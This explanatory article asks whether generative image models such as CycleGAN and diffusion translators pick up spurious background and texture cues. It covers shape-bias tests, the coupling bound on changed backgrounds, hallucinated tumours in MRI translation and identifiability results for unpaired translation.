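# Do generative image models pick up spurious background and texture cues, and can they be trusted to transform data?

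## Core and incidental features, and the models that generate or alter images

A generative image model is a neural network that creates new pictures or alters existing ones. Researchers use these models to make training data for other systems and to test those systems, for instance by changing one thing in a photograph and checking whether an image classifier then puts it in a different category. Both uses depend on the model changing the right thing. Classifiers often identify an object by its surroundings or surface texture, which is a well-known weakness. It is less clear whether generative models share this weakness, partly because the question can mean several things.

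### Cows, camels and the background

Suppose a dataset contains 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels. Of the cows, 475 (95%) stand on grass and 25 on sand. Of the camels, 25 (5%) stand on grass and 475 on sand. The animal's shape is a core feature, an attribute that makes a picture belong to its class. The grass is an incidental feature, because it accompanies cows in these data but doesn't make anything a cow. Most of the literature calls incidental features "spurious features". *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) makes the same distinction, and its example of an incidental feature is the fingers that tend to appear in photographs of a band aid.

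The link between cows and grass is a spurious correlation, meaning a statistical link that need not hold outside the dataset. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea in terms of stability, using cows and camels as a thought experiment. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the link is strong in both places, but its strength differs, and a classifier that relies on it will fail somewhere.

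A shortcut is a decision rule that exploits such a link. Here the rule could be "grass means cow, anything else means camel". It gets 475 cows and 475 camels right, which is 95% of the collection, without using any pixels from the animals, but it gets all 50 exceptions wrong. It would also score 95% on a test set with the same proportions, which would hide the problem. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the combination of class and background where it does worst, which is 0% for this rule.

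Training favours such rules because it lowers the average error, and the exceptions contribute little to that average. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes background colour as a very easy signal whose use barely raises the loss (the quantity that training minimises).

Real classifiers behave somewhat like this. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed a commercial tagging service a cow in an Alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "beach" and "water" but not "cow". They also trained a classifier on pictures from fixed wildlife cameras. It misclassified 19% of the animals at camera sites used in training and 41% at new sites.

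The Waterbirds dataset comes closest to the cow and camel numbers. It consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto scenery, with 95% of waterbirds over water and 95% of landbirds over land (*Just Train Twice*, 2021). In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a standard network on it in the ordinary way and measured 93.6% accuracy overall but 74.9% in the worst group. When they removed the 240 birds on mismatched backgrounds from the 4,795 training pictures, accuracy fell to 68.4% overall and 33.4% in the worst group. So the network did learn something about birds, and it learned a good deal from a small number of exceptions. Qwen3-VL, a large general-purpose model that handles both images and text, had a similar gap, with 86.5% overall and 70.6% in the worst group, even when the prompt told it to ignore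 the background.

### Shape against texture

Texture is harder to classify as core or incidental than background is, because a cow's hide, unlike the grass around it, is part of the cow. Still, in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, Sauer and Geiger (2021) argue that a classifier should answer "cow" for a purple cow on the moon, and they treat shape, texture and background as separate factors of an image.

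The best-known test of the balance between shape and texture comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They took 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, and 48 pictures of textures. With style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface of another, they combined these into 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People and networks then had to name a category for each. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape, out of all decisions that follow either cue:

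shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

Answers that match neither cue drop out of the calculation.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks in the main comparison were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. All four favoured texture, with shape biases of 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. When the team trained ResNet-50 on a copy of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category, its shape bias rose to 81%.

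Those results are for network designs from 2012 to 2015. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) list 87% for ViT-22B, a much larger classifier, and higher scores for the generative models they tested.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) also question the test itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture class takes up more of the picture. They removed one cue at a time instead. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed the textures, but only 28% after they shuffled small patches of the picture, which breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. They conclude that these networks depend on local shape. By their own measures, the smoothing left roughly half of the texture in place, so the 80%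 may overstate how well the network does without texture, though the gap between the two figures is large.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise this ratio in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* because a model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Low recognition rates do occur with the original images. When ImageNet networks may answer with any category, they name the shape correctly 4% of the time and the texture 21%. A shape bias score therefore measures which cue a model favours when the two conflict. It does not measure how well the model recognises either cue, or whether it would mistake a cow on sand for a camel.

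### Modelling the class or modelling the picture

An ordinary classifier models p(y|x), the probability of class y given picture x. Such a model can leave out anything that does not help to separate the classes. In the cow and camel pictures, it can leave out nearly everything except the background, which alone gives 95% accuracy.

A generative model that takes a class as its input models p(x|y), the probability of the whole picture given its class, so it has to account for the grass and sky as well as the horns and hide. A model that left out the animal's shape would fit the data badly, because pictures without a proper cow are improbable among cow pictures. A perfect model of the 500 cow pictures would also put 95% of its cows on grass. The dependence on background that counts as a shortcut in a classifier is therefore an accurate fit to the data in a generator.

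Bayes' rule turns one kind of model into the other:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

A generative classifier picks the class under which the generative model assigns the picture the highest probability. (With equal numbers of cows and camels, p(y) is the same for both and cancels.) Consider a cow on sand, and suppose shape and background vary independently within each class. The sand favours "camel" by 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. If the shape is 1,000 times as probable among cow pictures as among camel pictures, "cow" still wins by about 53 to 1. A generative model can therefore capture the full correlation between cows and grass and still classify the exceptions correctly, if it models shapes well. An exact p(y|x) would give the same answer by Bayes' rule, so a generative classifier and one that models p(y|x) directly differ only when training is imperfect.

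### How the models learn, and what they do

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). A GAN has two networks, a generator that turns random numbers into a picture and a discriminator that estimates the probability that a given picture is real rather than generated. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two kinds better and adjusts the generator to raise the discriminator's estimates for generated pictures. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states that, for any given generator, the best possible discriminator returns p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)), where p_data(x) and p_G(x) are the probabilities of picture x among real and generated pictures. Suppose a generator places half of its cows on sand, where only 5% of the real cows stand. A discriminator that used only the background would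 give a cow on sand a probability of 0.05/0.55, or 9%, of being real, and a cow on grass 66%. Training then pushes the generator towards grass until the proportions match, even if each picture of a cow on sand is realistic on its own.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In the notation of *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026), training adds random noise ε of strength σ to a clean picture x₀ to get x₀ + σε, then adjusts the network to minimize the squared error of its estimate of x₀. (In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), the network predicts the added noise instead, and the clean picture is calculated from that.) To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes this method as the state of the art for generating images, audio and video. The early steps matter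 for backgrounds because many clean pictures are possible under heavy noise, and the estimate with the smallest squared error is their average, which for "cow" contains a lot of green. As the noise decreases, the background becomes grass in about 95% of runs if the model has learned the data exactly. Many systems add classifier-free guidance, which compares the model's estimates with and without the condition "cow" and exaggerates the difference. Grass is part of that difference, so guidance may exaggerate it too.

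Models of both types can generate, translate and edit images. Text-to-image generation takes a written prompt, such as "a cow on a beach", and returns a new picture. Image translation takes a picture from one set and returns one that could belong to another, such as turning a photograph of a cow into a picture of a camel. In unpaired translation, the training data contain cows and camels but no cow matched with a camel in the same pose and place, so no example shows which parts of a picture should stay the same. Text-guided editing takes a picture and an instruction, such as "replace the cow with a camel", and should return the same scene with only that change.

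### Four ways to go wrong

Suppose someone gives an image-editing model a picture of a cow on grass and asks it to change the cow into a camel. The result may be a sandy-brown animal that still has a cow's body and no hump. Anyone who looks at the output can see that the model didn't make the requested change.

The model may also draw the camel flawlessly but turn the pasture into a desert. This is an unrequested change, meaning that the model altered an attribute the edit did not call for. Papers on editing also call it "overediting". Detecting it requires comparing the output with the original picture, because a camel in a desert looks normal. The fault can therefore arise in translation and editing but not in plain text-to-image generation, which has no original to preserve.

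A generator can also have a fault that shows up only across many pictures. Suppose someone asks a model trained on the 1,000 photographs for 1,000 pictures of "a cow", and 950 of the new pictures have grass. The model has reproduced a correlation in its training data, which is what it was trained to do. This is a fault only when someone needs cow pictures in which the background carries no information about the animal.

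If 95% of the cows in the training data stand on grass, and 990 of 1,000 generated cows do, the model has strengthened the correlation. To show this, a researcher needs a fair number of samples and the rate in the training data, which is often unknown for large commercial models. Twenty generated cows out of twenty on grass would prove little, because a model that matched the 95% rate would produce that result 36% of the time.

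Evidence that a model has one of these faults does not show that it has the others. A model that puts 95% of its cows on grass when the prompt doesn't specify a place may still put a cow on sand whenever the prompt asks for that, and may replace a cow with a camel without changing the pasture. An editing model that slightly shifts the colours of every picture makes unrequested changes that do not come from a correlation in its training data. One that returns its input untouched makes none of the requested changes and no unrequested ones.

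The faults can have a common cause, though. Sauer and Geiger describe a variational autoencoder, an older type of generative model, that learned from handwritten digits in which every zero was red. It could not produce a green zero, so a request for one would have failed. The cow pictures include 25 of cows on sand, so a model trained on them has at least some exceptions to learn from.

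## Why translating between two unpaired sets of images changes the background too

Suppose someone trains an unpaired translator to turn cows into camels, using the 500 pictures of each described above. The two sets differ in both animals and backgrounds, and the usual training method pushes the model to change both. The proportions of grass and sand determine how many backgrounds would have to change if training fully succeeded.

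### The CycleGAN objective

Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, introduced CycleGAN, the best-known method for unpaired translation. It trains two generators together. G turns pictures from set X (here cows) into pictures that could belong to set Y (camels), and F does the reverse. Each set also has a discriminator. For G, the adversarial term is

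L_GAN(G, D_Y) = E_y[log D_Y(y)] + E_x[log(1 − D_Y(G(x)))]

where E_y and E_x are averages over the two sets and D_Y is the camel set's discriminator. As in any GAN, training adjusts D_Y to raise this quantity and G to lower it, so the term rewards G for producing pictures that, taken together, look like the camel set. F has a matching term with its own discriminator, D_X.

The cycle term is

L_cyc(G, F) = E_x[‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁] + E_y[‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁]

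where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between pixels. It rewards generators that undo each other, so that a cow picture translated to a camel picture and back returns to the original. This requirement is called cycle consistency. The full objective is L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + λL_cyc(G, F), and Zhu and colleagues set λ to 10.

For some tasks they added an identity term:

L_identity(G, F) = E_y[‖G(y) − y‖₁] + E_x[‖F(x) − x‖₁]

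An identity loss penalizes the cow-to-camel generator for changing a picture that already shows a camel. Without this loss, a model trained to turn Monet's paintings into photographs often turned daytime scenes into sunsets, which satisfied the other loss terms equally well.

None of these terms compares a cow picture x with its translation G(x). The cycle term compares x with the result of translating G(x) back, and the identity term applies only to pictures already in the target set.

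### The minimum number of changed backgrounds

This objective defines the task only through two sets of pictures. As described earlier, training against a discriminator pushes a generator to match the target set's proportions of grass and sand. It also pushes the generator to match the frequency of every other attribute that is more common in one set than the other, whether it belongs to the animal or the scenery. CycleGAN's discriminators score overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels, so even a patch of plain grass with no animal in it affects the scores.

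The coupling inequality, a standard result in probability, turns this into a number. Let b be the background of an original picture and b′ the background of its translation. If the matching is exact, b′ has the same distribution as the backgrounds in the target set. For any background v, the share of pictures that have v both before and after translation can't exceed the share that has v in either set:

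P(b = b′ = v) ≤ min(p_X(v), p_Y(v))

Adding this up over all backgrounds and subtracting from 1 gives

P(b ≠ b′) ≥ 1 − Σ_v min(p_X(v), p_Y(v)) = ½ Σ_v |p_X(v) − p_Y(v)|

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With grass behind 95% of the cows and 5% of the camels, the distance is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A translator that matches the camel set exactly has to change the background of at least 450 of the 500 cow pictures.

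A translator that replaces every cow with a flawless camel and keeps every background would produce 475 camels on grass. A discriminator that used only the background would give each of these a 5% chance of being real, and each of the few camels on sand a 95% chance. The generator's loss would therefore remain well above its minimum, even though most people would call the translation correct.

Real training matches the target set only approximately, which weakens the bound. If the translator puts 80% of its camels on sand instead of 95%, the minimum share of backgrounds it must change falls from 90% to 75%. The bound also guarantees nothing about core features. An imperfectly trained model may add the sand but leave the animal with a cow's body, since CycleGAN had little success changing shapes. Other tasks should leave the core feature the same, such as turning handwritten digits into printed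 ones. If both sets contain equal numbers of each digit, the bound is zero, but a model could still turn sevens into threes and threes into sevens.

### Tumours that appear and disappear

The same pressure acts on tumours in medical images. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) translated brain scans from FLAIR to T1, two types of MRI image that show the same anatomy with different contrast. A correct translation keeps any tumour and adds none. They used 1,700 synthetic slices, half of them with tumours, and held back 300 for testing. From the other 1,400 they built training sets with 11 different shares of tumour slices among the T1 targets, from 0% to 100%.

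They trained three kinds of model on each mix, for a total of 33 models. CycleGAN learned from unpaired slices, and in every run half of its FLAIR slices had tumours. The other two kinds learned from matched pairs. One was a conditional GAN, whose discriminator receives the original alongside the translation. The other, the L1 model, has no discriminator and only minimises the pixel differences from the correct T1 slice.

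CycleGAN changed the diagnosis most. As the share of tumours in its target set rose, a classifier found tumours in more of the translated test slices. A CycleGAN trained with no tumours among its targets removed them from scans, and one trained only on tumour targets added them to healthy brains. Half of the source slices were healthy, so the coupling bound at either extreme is 50%. The conditional GAN gave steadier diagnoses, but its pixel error varied with the mix, and in the example images the tumours grew as their share in training rose. The L1 model changed least. It failed mainly when it was trained without tumours and then had to translate some. When trained only on tumour slices, it still translated healthy ones properly, probably because a slice with a tumour also contains plenty of healthy tissue.

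The classifier was a small neural network used in place of a doctor, and it was only 80% accurate. If it erred equally often in both directions, a true rise from 0% to 100% tumours would look like a rise from 20% to 80%, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But a constant error rate could not produce a trend across the 11 mixes. Cohen and colleagues also had the correct T1 slices for comparison, and they show some tumours fading or growing across the mixes while the classifier's answer stays the same, so the classifier understated the problem in those cases.

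The comparison between the kinds of model is less reliable, because only CycleGAN trained on source and target sets with different tumour rates. The other models trained on matched pairs, which had the same rate on both sides, and their steadier results may be due as much to that as to their objectives. Cohen and colleagues advise against showing such translations to doctors for diagnosis, but they don't object to using them as extra training data for other models.

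### Skies that become trees, and maps with invented roads

*Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar effect in street scenes. Jia and colleagues translated frames from the game Grand Theft Auto V into the style of Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. The game frames contain more sky and fewer trees than the photographs, and existing translators turned patches of sky into vegetation. The researchers call this "semantics flipping" and expect it in most unpaired datasets, because two collections rarely contain the same things in the same proportions unless someone has constructed them carefully.

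Their remedy, SRUNIT, adds a penalty to an existing translator called CUT. During training, it makes small random changes to the network's internal features for an input picture and penalises the generator if these change the content of the output. This should stop the generator from turning one of two nearly identical patches of sky into a tree while leaving the other as sky.

To measure flipping, Jia and colleagues used a network to label every pixel of the translated pictures ("road", "sky" and so on) and compared the labels with the true content of the originals. When turning label maps into street photographs, SRUNIT reached a pixel accuracy of 80.7%, against 75.1% for CUT and 66.4% for CycleGAN. For this task, they had sampled the two sets so that the contents differed more than usual. On the game frames the gain was small, with 67.2% for SRUNIT and 66.3% for CycleGAN. CycleGAN was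 slightly ahead on mean intersection over union (23.8 against 22.7), which averages the overlap between predicted and true regions over all classes. The penalty makes flipping harder, but the objective still includes the adversarial term, which encourages it.

Common measures of image quality can hide the problem. The Fréchet Inception Distance, for instance, compares the translated images as a group with the target set. Jia and colleagues left it out of their evaluation because a translator can improve that score by changing what the images show to match the proportions of content in the target set.

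In a more extreme case, the target pictures contain something that the source pictures never do, such as the place names printed on maps but not on aerial photographs. Wu, Chen and colleagues built three such datasets for *StegoGAN*. The source and test pictures lacked a certain feature that some or all of the target pictures had, so any instance of it in the output was false. As they raised the share of target maps with highways from 0% to 65% in one dataset, the rate of false highway pixels rose for all five existing methods they tested, including CycleGAN and SRUNIT.

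In another experiment, the source brain scans were all healthy and 60% of the target scans had tumours. A tumour detector marked 21.9 of every 10,000 pixels as tumour in CycleGAN's translations, and 15.1 in SRUNIT's. CycleGAN's false-positive rate per instance, which appears to mean per scan, was 22.7%. If the translations had matched the target set exactly, 60% of them would have had tumours. The lower rate is consistent with training that matches the target only roughly, but the detector may also have missed some tumours.

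StegoGAN, their own model, gives the unmatched feature a separate route. When it translates a map into an aerial photograph, a small network scores whether each part of the internal features has a counterpart among photographs. The model draws the photograph from the parts that do and passes the rest, such as the place names, directly to the generator that draws maps. During training, that generator receives place names from real maps, so it can get past the discriminator without generating its own. After training, the separate route is switched off, and the maps come out without names. StegoGAN produced no false highways at any share, and on the brain scans it cut the false tumour pixels to 1.1 per 10,000.

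Wu and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what has no counterpart is subjective, and that users have to tune how much the model sets aside. In the place-name data, some versions also treated rivers and highways as unmatched. The method would probably help little with cows and camels, because sand and grass have counterparts in both sets and differ only in their proportions.

### Whether the return journey protects the background

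Cycle consistency helps somewhat but does not prevent these changes, even though a cow on grass has to come back as a cow on grass. Zhu and colleagues tested CycleGAN with and without the cycle term on street scenes with known correct answers. Adding the term raised pixel accuracy from 0.51 to 0.52 when the model turned label maps into photographs, and from 0.53 to 0.58 in the other direction. Without it, the model sometimes produced the same label map for every photograph.

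A translator can satisfy the cycle term and still change every background. Suppose G turns cows into camels and swaps grass with sand. The 475 cows on grass become camels on sand and the 25 cows on sand become camels on grass, exactly matching the proportions of the camel set. F turns camels into cows and swaps the backgrounds again, so every picture returns to its original. If the animals are perfect, both the adversarial and the cycle terms reach their optimum. The identity term doesn't rule out the swap either, because G can leave real camel pictures unchanged and swap backgrounds only when the input shows a cow. A translator that keeps every background also has a cycle loss of zero, but its adversarial loss is worse. The swap therefore scores better on the full objective, even though it changes all 500 backgrounds, 50 more than needed to match the camel set.

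A background can even vanish from view and still come back. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. In one photograph a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed plain grey in that spot, yet the photograph reconstructed from the map had the dots in the right places. The generator had encoded them in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern that people can hardly see. (Steganography is the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking material, and StegoGAN takes its name from it.)

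Chu and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the generated maps before translating them back. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as any larger amount did, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, in which neighbouring pixels shift together, had little effect, so most of the hidden information was in fine detail. When they pasted a tree onto a field in the photograph, the generated map changed far beyond the tree's location.

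A cow-to-camel translator could do the same by painting sand over a meadow and hiding a record of the grass in the image for the reverse translation. The cycle term requires the image to retain that information, but a person may not be able to see it. Adding noise or blur during training blocks this method, but it would not stop the translator from simply swapping grass and sand, which needs no hidden record.

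### Many mappings fit equally well

The swap is one case of a general result. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) uses automorphisms of a set of pictures as its central object. An automorphism is a reversible rearrangement φ that sends each picture to another and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Mirroring every picture is an example if cows face left as often as right.

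Suppose G and F together have zero loss under the adversarial and cycle terms. Replace G with a generator that first applies φ and then G, and replace F with one that first applies F and then undoes φ. The outputs still match the target set, because φ didn't alter the distribution of the inputs. The return journey still works, because

φ⁻¹(F(G(φ(x)))) = φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x

So the new pair has zero loss too. Moriakov and colleagues also proved the converse, that any two zero-loss solutions differ by exactly one such rearrangement. There are therefore as many zero-loss solutions as automorphisms, and sets of natural images have a great many automorphisms.

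They then checked whether networks learn the unwanted solutions. They trained CycleGAN to translate a set of handwritten digits into itself, where the obvious solution is to change nothing. The model instead learned to permute the digits, for example turning twos into sixes and sixes into twos. With equal numbers of each digit, the coupling bound is zero, so these changes weren't forced and happened because the objective allowed them.

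The identity term narrows the choice of solutions. If undoing the rearrangement φ doesn't stretch distances between pictures, replacing a solution with its rearranged version raises the loss by at most 2 · α_id · E‖φ(x) − x‖, where α_id is the weight of the identity term. A rearrangement that affects only a few pixels therefore raises the loss only slightly, even if those pixels show a tumour. On brain scans, Moriakov and colleagues compared a translator's outputs with mirrored versions. Without the identity term, the losses were close, at 0.83 for the original outputs and 1.01 for the mirrored ones, although the mirrored scans were much further from the correct answers. With the identity term at a weight of 10, the losses were 0.46 and 2.31. Adding the term hardly changed the quality of the unmirrored translations in that direction, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 23.8 decibels before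 and 24.6 after.

### Whether simple networks find the meaningful mapping

CycleGAN often gives sensible results despite this, so something other than the objective must determine which solution it finds. Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017), in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, propose that it is network size. Turning a striped handbag into a striped shoe takes a simpler function than one that also changes stripes into checks and checks into stripes. A network with just enough layers to match the target set may be too small to represent the more complex mappings.

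They tested this on photographs of faces with DiscoGAN, a method similar to CycleGAN, and varied the number of layers. To see whether a face kept its identity, they compared a face-recognition network's descriptions of it before and after translation. When they translated men into women, the similarity was 0.30 with four layers, 0.27 with six, and 0.10 with eight. The models with more layers matched the target set better, with the discrepancy falling from 0.53 to 0.20 to 0.09. Small networks could also find well-aligned mappings between faces without any cycle term, though this didn't work for handbags and shoes.

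These results support the hypothesis for mappings that scramble content arbitrarily. A preference for simple mappings does much less to preserve an attribute whose frequency differs between the sets. It can only select among mappings that match the target, and for cows and camels, the mapping that keeps the background doesn't match. The simplest mapping that does may well swap grass and sand, because it applies one rule to every picture. Changing exactly 450 backgrounds would require another rule to pick out the 50 pictures that keep theirs.

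The trade-off in the face experiment also fits the coupling bound, since the smaller network preserved more of the input but matched the target set less closely. In another experiment, Galanti and colleagues trained networks to translate a set of pictures into itself and rewarded them for changing each picture. The small networks still returned their input unchanged, while larger ones kept the subject and changed the colour of the background.

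### What it takes to determine the mapping

An objective identifies a mapping if that mapping is its only optimal solution. Shrestha and Fu (2024) showed in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* that matching two whole sets almost never identifies a mapping. Unwanted rearrangements exist for any continuous distribution that has positive density everywhere on a connected region without holes. For a bell curve with mean μ, the rearrangement is reflection about the mean, h(x) = 2μ − x.

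Their remedy is to split both sets by an attribute u that should stay the same, such as hair colour when photographs of faces become cartoons, and to match each group separately with a single translator. A reflection that leaves one bell curve unchanged will move another with a different mean, so the more the groups differ, the fewer rearrangements fit all of them. The exact requirement is that for any two separate regions A and B of the source set (each open, connected and non-empty), at least one group has different probabilities of falling in A and in B:

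P(A | u) ≠ P(B | u) for some u

If a correct mapping exists and this condition holds, the correct mapping is the only optimal solution.

For cows and camels, u could be the background. The translator would then have to turn cows on grass into pictures that match camels on grass, and cows on sand into pictures that match camels on sand. Both sides of each comparison have the same background, so a translator that matches both groups exactly has to keep it. This works because the background labels specify what to preserve. Every picture needs one, though Shrestha and Fu suggest that a model such as CLIP, which matches pictures with text, can supply them. The translator would also have only 25 camels on grass to learn from.

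Shrestha and Fu assume that a correct one-to-one mapping exists, pairing each picture with one in the other set that has the same content. They concede that this assumption can be strict. If background counts as content, the full cow and camel sets can't satisfy it, because pairing every picture with one that has the same background would require both sets to have the same share of grass backgrounds. Splitting the sets by background removes this obstacle, but unlabeled attributes that differ in frequency between the sets would still pose the same problem.

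A more recent result makes the same assumption but needs far fewer labels. In *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) proved that one matched pair can be enough. They require that each part of the input affect only a limited part of the output, in a pattern that makes the influences distinguishable. They then search for the translator with the fewest such influences that still matches the target set and the known pair. In practice, they recommend up to ten pairs for pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. Their proof assumes that a content-preserving mapping produced the target set from the source set, so it applies to two renderings of the same scenes but not to cows that mostly stand on grass and camels that mostly stand on sand.

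*Multi-domain image generation and translation with identifiability guarantees* restricts the model to a form of minimal change between the sets. That could rule out needless rearrangements, but any mapping that matches the camel set exactly must still change at least 90% of the backgrounds. Some earlier theories assumed that what the sets share is statistically independent of what distinguishes them, which would be doubtful in data full of spurious correlations. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) separates the two without that assumption. Its experiments use GANs, and it leaves diffusion models to future work.

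### Diffusion and flow models

Newer translators often replace the GAN with a diffusion model or with flow matching, in which a network learns the direction and speed at which to move a picture from one set towards the other. These models are easier to train, but many still aim to turn one distribution into another, and the coupling bound does not depend on the method used to match them. When Shrestha and Fu (2025) translated photographs of faces into cartoons in *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability*, both flow matching and CycleGAN produced cartoons of unrelated people.

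They adapted their group-by-group method to flow matching, which usually moves images along straight paths. Where paths from different groups cross, the network can learn only the average direction, so an image may end up in the wrong group. Their version therefore learns a separate set of curved paths for each group. Like the GAN version, it needs labels for the attributes to preserve.

SDEdit, a diffusion translator, instead adds noise to the original picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, which for this task would be trained on the target set. *PRISM* (2026) criticises SDEdit and two later methods, EGSDE and SDDM, because a single setting for the whole picture controls how much of the original survives. In SDEdit that setting is the amount of noise. A little noise keeps the grass but also much of the cow, while a lot removes both, and a model trained on the 500 camel pictures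 would then fill in sand about 95% of the time. The criticism supports *PRISM*'s own method, which learns what to preserve feature by feature, but the limitation follows from how the older methods work.

CycleGAN-Turbo, another recent translator, adds small trainable parts to a text-to-image model already trained on a much larger collection of pictures. That collection may include many camels on grass, which could make the model better at separating the animal from its surroundings. But if the further training rewards outputs that match these 500 camel pictures, it still pushes the model to replace the grass with sand.

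## Whether generators handle texture better than shape

CycleGAN is trained to match every difference between two sets of pictures, but it changes colour and texture far better than shape. Zhu and colleagues found that it often succeeded at tasks like turning horses into zebras, but had little success with tasks that required new shapes. When they trained a model to turn dogs into cats, it made only minimal changes to the pictures. A similar model trained to turn cows into camels would probably be better at turning the grass into sand, which the user didn't ask for, than at giving the animal a hump.

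Zhu and colleagues suspected that the generator's design was the cause. The discriminator and the cycle term also contribute, and later experiments give some idea of how much.

### Patches, layout and the return journey

CycleGAN uses the same type of discriminator as *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016), which trained translators on matched pairs. The discriminator estimates whether each small patch of a picture is real and averages the results. This treats pixels more than a patch apart as independent, a common assumption in models of texture, and Isola and colleagues describe their discriminator as "a form of texture/style loss". In a picture 256 pixels wide, a patch of 70 by 70 pixels may contain a cat's ear or muzzle but rarely the whole animal. If every patch looks like part of a cat, the picture scores well even when the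 parts don't form a whole cat.

Judging only small patches matters less when the training data has matched pairs, because another loss term compares the output with the correct picture, which enforces the overall layout. Small patches even worked better there. Isola and colleagues generated street scenes and had a segmentation network label them. Pixel accuracy was 0.66 with a discriminator that judged 70-pixel patches and 0.42 with one that judged the whole picture. CycleGAN also uses patches but has no correct picture for comparison, so none of its loss terms checks the animal's overall shape.

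The generators' design also makes it easier to keep the original layout. Isola and colleagues designed theirs for tasks where input and output show the same structure with different surfaces, and added connections that carry details such as edges directly from early layers to late ones. CycleGAN's generator comes from work on style transfer and on sharpening images. It shrinks the picture to a quarter of its width, passes it through a series of blocks that each add a correction to their input, and enlarges it again. Every position in the network still corresponds to a small area of the picture, so the network can recolour fur in place but has to move information between positions to shorten a muzzle.

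The cycle term discourages such changes in shape. If G shortens a dog's muzzle, F has to redraw it at its original length and position, and every pixel along a misplaced edge adds to the loss. The identity term, if a model uses one, also discourages these changes. If both generators return every picture unchanged, both terms are zero, so only the adversarial term pushes them to change anything.

In *Contrastive Learning for Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation*, Park, Efros and colleagues run a fairly clean test of the cycle term. Their translator, CUT, has the same generator and discriminator designs as CycleGAN but no cycle term. Instead, training rewards each output patch for resembling the input patch at the same location more than it resembles other input patches, as measured by the network's internal features. In the training pictures, zebras fill 36.8% of the pixels and horses only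 17.9%, because more of the zebra pictures are close-ups. CUT's zebras filled 30.8% of the output, against 19.1% for CycleGAN's. A CUT variant that weighted the patch comparison more heavily and also trained on mirrored pictures reached 25.9%.

The same architecture can therefore enlarge an animal if the loss allows it, and Park and colleagues also report dramatic changes of shape when CUT turns cats into dogs. Someone who wanted the same horse with stripes would count the enlargement as an unrequested change. Park and colleagues acknowledge that CUT can also paint stripes on the background, and the segmentation network that measured the zebras may have counted some of those stripes as part of the animal.

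### How much a different design helps

*Improving Shape Deformation in Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (Gokaslan, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2018) changed all three parts in its model, GANimorph. The discriminator still outputs a separate score for each pixel, but it computes each score from widely spaced points across the picture. The generator processes the image at several scales. The cycle term mostly compares the structure of whole areas and gives less weight to differences between individual pixels.

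The models translated cats into dogs and dogs into cats, and a segmentation network called DeepLabV3 labelled the results. The table gives the share of labelled non-background pixels that the network assigned to the target animal. DiscoGAN is an older translator whose discriminator judges the whole picture at once.

| Model | Cat to dog | Dog to cat |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.01% | 2.67% |
| DiscoGAN | 75.38% | 96.95% |
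| GANimorph with a patch discriminator | 42.90% | 91.77% |
| GANimorph with a whole-picture discriminator | 93.60% | 91.41% |
| GANimorph with a pixel-only cycle term | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| GANimorph | 98.57% | 100.00% |

For cats to dogs, going back to a patch discriminator removes more than half of the improvement over CycleGAN. For dogs to cats, it removes only about 8 points out of 97, so most of the gain there came from the other changes. The experiment doesn't measure how much each of those contributed. The version with a pixel-only cycle term collapsed in training, so GANimorph needs the new term to train at all, but this doesn't show how much the term helps with shape.

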